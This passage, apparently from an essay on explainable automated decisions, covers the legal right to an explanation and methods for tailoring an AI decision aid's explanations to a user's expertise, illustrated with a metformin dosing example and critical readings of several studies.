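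A firm can also choose a system it can explain. Górski notes that some credit models, such as logistic regression, use a formula that a trained person can follow, and a firm could truthfully summarise that formula for a customer. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) examines the right to an explanation alongside the GDPR's rule that firms must build data protection into their systems from the start. Under this approach, a language model might put the explanation into plain words, but the facts would come from the scoring program's records.

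The objection therefore succeeds against firms that ask a language model to explain its own decision and send the customer whatever it writes. But simpler systems can meet the Court's standard, so the objection doesn't show that the standard is impossible. Complexity is no excuse, so a firm that can't find out what procedure its system applied may have to stop using that system for fully automated decisions.

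Customers will still find it hard to tell whether an explanation is true. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her and a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check the firm's explanation. The Court did not require such a list. The commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory for contestation" because it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome procedure for weighing competing interests. A customer who suspects her explanation is false may need an authority or a court to check it, much as a physician who doubts a trace needs someone who can test the program.

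## How an AI system can fit its explanation to the user

A decision aid that has accurate facts and steps to explain its advice on metformin still has to choose what to show, and it may have no information about the reader beyond one typed question. It has to estimate how much the reader knows about the field, choose the content and then the style, present the text, and check whether it helped. An error at one stage carries over to the next.

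### Estimating expertise from words and typing

People who know a field tend to word their questions differently from newcomers, and they may also type its technical terms more fluently. Park, Tark and Gong (2026) combined these two signals in *ExPerT*. Forty students of chemistry, computer science and business used a chatbot to research one task in each of the three fields. Before sending each query, they rated their own expertise on its topic on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The program logged every key press and calculated each word's typing speed, gaps between keys and number of deletions. GPT-4.1 then estimated the student's expertise on the topic of a new query from its wording, its typing data and ten of the student's other queries with their self-ratings.

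| Basis for the estimate | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Wording and typing | 0.40 |
| Wording alone | 0.49 |
| Typing alone | 0.79 |
| Best earlier method tested | 1.16 |

In one case, a student who rated themselves an expert asked the chatbot for "everything" about two ways of scheduling computer tasks. The wording alone suggested a novice who wanted an overview, but the student had typed the technical terms quickly and evenly, and the method that combined wording with typing patterns correctly classified the student as an expert.

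Park and colleagues emphasise that their method's error was 65.7% lower than that of the best earlier method. However, 651 of the 1,270 queries came from self-rated novices, so a program that always answered "novice" would also have beaten the earlier method, with an average error of about 0.95. Using typing data reduced the error by 18% compared with wording alone, a modest gain for recording every keystroke.

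The method was also weakest on experts, with an F1 score of 0.43 compared with 0.86 for novices. Experts supplied just 45 queries. The method did worse when the ten examples came from other students, as they would for a new user. Typing also varies with the keyboard, tiredness and motor impairments. The study had disabled copying and pasting, but a patient who pastes a sentence from a laboratory report leaves no typing data and may sound like a physician.

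A longer conversation gives a system more information about the user. In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) collected 515 conversations in which people shopped with a chatbot for a bicycle, laptop, camera, smartwatch or pair of running shoes. Each participant read a story about someone's needs, such as photographing birds at a nature reserve, and had to find the product that met those needs. Participants also judged 30 factual statements about that type of product. Kostric and colleagues classed the bottom fifth on this test as novices, the top fifth as experts and the rest as intermediate.

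As expected, experts and novices used different vocabulary. Experts on bicycles favoured words such as "brake", "gravel" and "motor", while novices favoured "recommend" and "need". Experts mentioned 9.0 specific product features per conversation and novices 6.8. Experts also described the intended use more often, because they wrote more altogether. Features made up 62.6% of the experts' descriptions and 59.8% of the novices', so the balance between features and intended use does little to distinguish the groups.

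Language models could not use these differences to classify people reliably. The best model that Kostric and colleagues trained for the task put 52% of people in the right group, and the best one that they only prompted put 49%. By their definition, about 60% of participants were intermediate, so labeling everyone intermediate would probably have worked at least as well.

### Asking the user

A system can also ask users about their expertise. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) introduced PASSING, a program that asks users what they know and how they reason before it answers. It then places them on the Dreyfus model, a five-level scale of skill from novice to expert. It needed only 1.2 questions on average.

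PASSING learned what to ask by practising on simulated users, whose assigned level determined how many of the concepts behind a question they knew. After each round, a language model identified the most revealing questions and turned them into general strategies. In a later stage, the simulated users could refuse to answer, so PASSING also had to learn to phrase its questions in a way people would accept.

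With new simulated users, PASSING identified the right level 77–87% of the time, compared with 16–22% for models that used only the query. Its accuracy was 56–77% with ten graduate students who played users at assigned levels.

The comparison with guessing overstates PASSING's advantage. The queries were exam questions, and Cao and Huang assigned the levels separately, so the wording gave no clue to the user's level and a guess could do no better than chance. Real novices and experts word their questions differently, if only slightly. The role-players had also read sample answers and descriptions of the five levels much like the ones PASSING used to classify them, which probably made them easier to classify than real users.

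The system can simply ask "How expert are you?", but the evidence on self-ratings is mixed. Kostric and colleagues found only a weak correlation between self-ratings and test scores, which is reason for caution. Self-rated novices also found the right product more often than self-rated experts did (44% against 36%), though that gap could be chance. In the study by Park and colleagues, students who rated themselves proficient or expert scored above 7 out of 9 on average in a quiz after the task, and novices scored between 5.1 and 5.8. Students may judge how much chemistry they have studied more accurately than shoppers judge how much they understand about laptops. A question about a specific experience, such as "Have you adjusted metformin for a patient with weak kidneys before?", leaves less room for misjudgment than a general rating.

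### Choosing between facts and steps

An estimate of expertise is useful only if it leads to a better choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is an expert, $L_N$ the loss if a novice gets steps, and $L_E$ the loss if an expert gets facts. Suppose for now that the other two combinations cost nothing. Showing steps then has an expected loss of $(1-p)L_N$, and showing facts has an expected loss of $pL_E$. Steps are better when

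$$p > \frac{L_N}{L_N + L_E}.$$

Suppose $L_N$ is 3 and $L_E$ is 1, because a novice who misapplies a step could harm a patient, while an expert who gets facts may only lose time. These losses and the others below are invented. The threshold is then 0.75. If $p$ is 0.6, showing facts has an expected loss of 0.6 and showing steps has an expected loss of 1.2, so the system should show facts even though the user is probably an expert. A question that revealed whether the user is an expert would remove the remaining loss, so it would be worth asking if the loss from the user's time and annoyance were less than 0.6.

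Real questions rarely settle the matter. If the answer identifies experts and novices correctly with probability $a$, a system that acts on it has an expected loss of

$$0.4(1-a)\times 3 + 0.6(1-a)\times 1 = 1.8(1-a).$$

When $a$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.36, so the question is worth only 0.24. When $a$ is two-thirds, the loss is 0.6 again and the question is worth nothing.

Experts can also be rare, which makes it harder to identify them with confidence. In the data that Park and colleagues collected, 13% of queries came from people who rated themselves proficient or expert. Suppose a detector is right about 85% of these people and about 85% of everyone else. When it reports an expert, the probability that it is right is

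$$\frac{0.13 \times 0.85}{0.13 \times 0.85 + 0.87 \times 0.15} \approx 0.46.$$

This is well below 0.75, so the system should still show facts. On a hospital ward, where most users are clinicians, a detector with the same accuracy could justify showing steps. A designer may therefore learn more from where people use a system than from how they type.

The rule so far is based on the assumption that experts need steps and novices need facts, but what people need also depends on their purpose. The formula still works if $p$ is the probability that this person needs steps now and the losses are those from giving the wrong kind of explanation. The system may then do better to ask "Do you want to understand this advice or carry it out?" than to ask about the user's expertise.

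Designers of current systems also disagree about who needs steps. Park and colleagues instructed their chatbot to give beginners "structured, step-by-step guidance" and experts dense, theoretical answers, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that experts prefer steps. Cao and Huang say that experts want the conclusion first, in telegraphic form. Neither study compared facts with steps, so a designer can't use them to estimate $L_N$ and $L_E$. That would require giving each kind of text to both groups and counting the mistakes that follow.

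### Choosing the style

People seem to like answers more when they are tailored to their expertise. In the main experiment by Park and colleagues, students rated ordinary answers 3.71 out of 5 on average, and answers tailored to their self-rated expertise 4.36. Sixteen of the students later returned to compare three answers to their own earlier queries.

| Answer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Not tailored | 3.59 |
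| Tailored to the student's own rating | 4.01 |
| Tailored to the program's estimate | 3.98 |

The last two hardly differ, so the program's errors apparently reduced satisfaction very little. But the tailored answers differed in terminology, detail and complexity all at once, so we can't tell which change the students liked. Changing only the wording might have satisfied them just as much.

A system should therefore choose style separately from content. Connected prose is a reasonable default for everyone, since both the AI experts and the laypeople in the study by Feustel and colleagues preferred it. The system can match its terms to the reader's. Someone who asks about "my kidney number" should get "your kidney test result (eGFR)", and someone who writes "eGFR" can get the abbreviation alone. Mistakes in style usually do little harm. A physician loses only a few seconds on a definition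 she doesn't need, but she loses more if the explanation leaves out the dose limit.

### Writing at the level requested

Even when a system correctly estimates a user's level, the language model may not write an explanation at that level. *ELI-Why* tested this with questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" GPT-4 answered each question for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the requested level judged which of these readers each answer suited. Their judgments matched the requested level about half the time across 400 questions, compared with a third for random guessing. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also picked texts from the web for each level, and raters' judgments of these texts matched the intended level 79% of the time.

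Raters judged most of GPT-4's texts suitable for high-school readers. At higher requested levels, the texts used more uncommon words and were longer, rising from an average of 4.6 sentences at the elementary level to 8.5 at the graduate level. But the elementary texts averaged only 54 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text and scores in the fifties usually correspond to the later years of high school. The texts that raters found far simpler than requested tended to answer questions like those on the online forum *Explain Like I'm Five*, and GPT-4 may have simplified some of them because it had learned to answer such questions that way.

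The raters saw texts by a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the 50% figure is probably out of date. The experiment still gives designers a reason to test whether readers can tell apart the versions of an explanation that a system writes. A readability formula can flag an elementary text with long sentences, but it can't detect a short sentence that relies on an idea the reader doesn't know.

Procedural text has a further problem, because a model can write fluent steps that are wrong or in the wrong order. The tutoring system Ivy, which *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* describes, addresses this with a task model, a formal description of a skill that human experts have prepared in advance. One example is a puzzle in which guards and prisoners must cross a river without an unsafe mix on either bank. The task model has three parts:

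- The task is the goal, with the conditions that must hold before and after it.
- The method is a set of states and the moves allowed between them. A move is allowed only if the situation is safe both before and after it.
- The knowledge consists of the things involved, such as guards, prisoners and the boat.

When a student asks how to bring a guard back safely, Ivy retrieves the relevant parts of the task model. A language model drafts an answer from one part, revises it with each of the others, and cuts whatever the question doesn't require. It is instructed to describe only allowed moves and to connect them to the goal. If the task model doesn't cover a question, Ivy searches the course materials instead.

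Four systems each answered 20 questions from a graduate course on AI, all using GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy with detailed task model | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Ivy with simpler task model | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT with course transcripts | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT alone | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Having a task model helped a great deal, but the detailed model produced no more correct answers than the simpler one. Among correct answers, experts rated the detailed model's higher for how well they broke a problem into parts (1.5 out of 2, against 1.3). The experts were all on Ivy's own team, and the study did not test whether students learned more.

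For each branch, a task model for metformin could store the condition (eGFR below 30), the action (stop), the reason (the drug builds up) and the authority behind the rule. The factual and procedural explanations would both come from this one record, so they could not contradict each other. The record would also help keep a language model from telling an American prescriber that the US label sets a maximum of 1,000 mg for this patient.

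### Putting both kinds of explanation in layers

A system can sometimes avoid choosing between facts and steps by using layered text, which shows everyone a short explanation and lets each reader open more. Suppose layered text adds a loss of 0.2 for every reader, because finding the right part takes extra effort. With the losses used earlier, layered text beats facts alone when $p$ is above 0.2, and beats steps alone when $p$ is below about 0.93. Between those values, layered text is the best of the three options, so the system needs little information about the reader.

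The table shows the metformin explanation in layers, with an invented test date. A physician, a newly qualified nurse and the patient can all use it.

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Always visible | Review the metformin dose. The latest eGFR is 38, from the blood test of 3 November. At this level the drug can build up in the blood, so weigh the benefit of continuing against the risk. |
| What to do | 1. Check that the result belongs to this patient and that there is no newer one. 2. Weigh how much metformin is helping against the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal excess of acid. Dehydration raises this risk. 3. If the patient continues, consider a maximum of 1,000 mg a day. This limit comes from European guidance, and the US label has no equivalent. 4. Repeat the blood test at least once a year, and more often if the patient is elderly or likely to lose more kidney function.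 5. If the eGFR falls below 30, stop metformin. |
| Why | Metformin leaves the body largely through the kidneys. At an eGFR of 38 they filter less than they should, so the drug can build up. Metformin also makes the liver take up less lactate, and too much lactate makes the blood acidic. |
| How the program reached this advice | The program read the value 38 from the laboratory record, matched it to the rule for 30–44 and returned the advice for that band. The rule does not take account of age or other medicines. |
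| For the patient | Your kidneys clear metformin from your body, and your latest test suggests that they are working more slowly than they should. Ask your doctor whether your dose needs to change. If you become dehydrated, for example through severe vomiting, stop taking metformin for a short time and speak to your doctor. |

The top layer gives the test result with its date, which any reader can check, and one thing to do. A physician may need nothing else, or may open the reasoning trace if the result of 38 surprises her. The nurse can follow the steps and look up the reason for any of them under "Why". The patient's layer has its own steps because a patient can't carry out the prescriber's.

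An explanation should include a trace of the program's reasoning only if the program actually applies the rule the trace shows. Where the law gives people a right to the trace, it has to be easy to find.

The figure of 0.2 is correct only if users open the layer they need. They may not, because in the experiments with knowledge-based systems, small changes in how easily users could reach an explanation changed what they read. The system therefore still has to choose which layer to open by default, and it can use the threshold to do so. If it chooses the wrong layer, the user can still reach the right text with one click.

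### Letting people ask follow-up questions

Dialogue goes further than layers because readers can ask for something the designer didn't prepare. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 60 people without expertise in AI standard explanations of how programs classify images. A third could then question EMCEE, a language model the researchers had trained for such conversations. Another third questioned the model it was based on, and the rest read background material on their own.

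The people who talked to EMCEE improved most. They understood the explanations better, trusted them more and were better at using them to choose the best of several AI models. The comparison with the untrained model suggests that both the quality of the answers and the chance to ask questions matter. To improve that quality, Zhang and colleagues used a second program to remove false statements from the training conversations, but it classified only 79.5% of test statements correctly. Some errors probably remained, and novices would have had trouble spotting them.

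*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports less encouraging results. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some got only the advice, while others could also look up five kinds of explanation, including the sequence of steps behind a prediction, either on a dashboard or through a chatbot. One chatbot offered buttons, another steered people towards the features they had considered important, and a third used GPT-4 to answer questions users asked in their own words.

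| Support | Average time for the whole study |
|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot that steered the user | 45 minutes |
| Chatbot with buttons | 52 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 minutes |

He et al. report that conversation improved understanding and trust to a limited extent compared with the dashboard. But people relied too much on the AI with either interface, and the GPT-4 chatbot made this worse. Across all the groups, people were right 64.5% of the time, which is less often than if they had accepted every piece of advice. They rated the dashboard and the chatbots as about equally clear and useful.

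The two studies are compatible because their participants had different tasks. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to understand an explanation, and answering their questions patiently helps with that, whereas those in the study by He and colleagues had to decide whether particular advice was right, and a fluent conversation may have made the advice seem better supported than it was. A physician with 30 alerts to clear also can't spend several extra minutes on each. For the metformin aid, follow-up questions make most sense as an option below the layered explanation, with answers that come from the task model and the patient's record.

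### Checking whether the explanation worked

A chatbot could fit an explanation to a user by asking two short questions, without a profile of the user. In the second experiment in *ELI-Why*, participants read an explanation and said whether it introduced a concept they hadn't known. If it didn't, they got a version for more educated readers. If it did, they said whether the new concept connected to something they already knew, and if not, they got a simpler version. The experiment suggests that this is a better check than the usual one of asking whether an explanation was helpful, which measures satisfaction.

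The results also show why a user's education level alone is not enough to fit an explanation to them. Raters had already matched the explanations to the right level, yet participants with graduate degrees in physics found the graduate-level text informative for only 19% of the questions. Two people with the same degree can lack quite different knowledge, and only a check on the particular explanation will show what each is missing.

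When mistakes are dangerous, the system can test whether the reader is able to use the text. After the metformin explanation, it might ask, "What would you do if the next eGFR were 28?" Suppose the system thinks there is a 60% chance that a nurse can apply the steps safely. Suppose also that 95% of people who can apply them would answer correctly, and 30% of people who can't would guess correctly. A correct answer raises the probability to

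$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.83,$$

and a wrong answer lowers it to about 0.10. With the threshold of 0.75, the nurse who answers correctly gets the steps next time, and the one who doesn't gets the facts behind them first. Few physicians would put up with a quiz after every alert, but a training mode could include one, and in ordinary use the system can learn from which layers people open and what they ask next.

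### When the system misjudges the user

Some methods make a wrong estimate of the user's expertise hard to correct. In one version of the prompts that Kostric and colleagues tested, the estimate could rise during a conversation but never fall. A patient who pasted one line from a specialist's letter could be treated as an expert for the rest of the conversation and get "renal excretion" where he needed "your kidneys". The system should be able to lower its estimate as well as raise it, and users should be able to see and change it. A visible setting such as "Explain medical terms: on" would let the patient correct the error quickly.

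A person can be expert in one field and new to another, such as a cardiologist who asks about company accounts. Park and colleagues therefore estimate expertise anew for each query, and their students' self-ratings did change between topics and even within a session. But the method bases its starting estimate on a random sample of the person's other queries, and its instructions discourage going more than one level below that estimate. If most of the cardiologist's earlier questions were about medicine, the program may treat her as a proficient user when she first asks about accounting. A system should keep a separate estimate for each field and start each new one near the average for people who ask about that field.

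An AI system should put medical steps and software steps in separate layers, because a pharmacist who knows metformin well may still be new to the prescribing program.

A system can fail novices even when it identifies them correctly, and this failure is the hardest to notice. If it always gives them factual explanations, they may never practise the steps they need to progress. They also get no chance to show improvement, so the system's estimate of their expertise stays low and it keeps choosing facts.

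The decision rule allows this because $L_N$ counts only the loss in the present case. Suppose working through the steps once, with support, would reduce a novice's loss by 0.5 in each of the next four cases. The net loss from showing steps is then $3 - 4 \times 0.5 = 1$, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If the benefit lasted for six cases, the net loss would be zero and the system should show the steps to everyone. A patient who will never prescribe anything would not get this benefit, so the adjustment applies to trainees and others who will face the task again.

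For a newly qualified nurse, the system could begin with the facts and a fully worked case. In the next case, it could leave out the last step and ask her to fill it in. It could then leave out more steps as she succeeds, in line with the expertise reversal effect. By the tenth case, she might see only the eGFR and its date, decide for herself, and then open the program's steps to compare them with her own.
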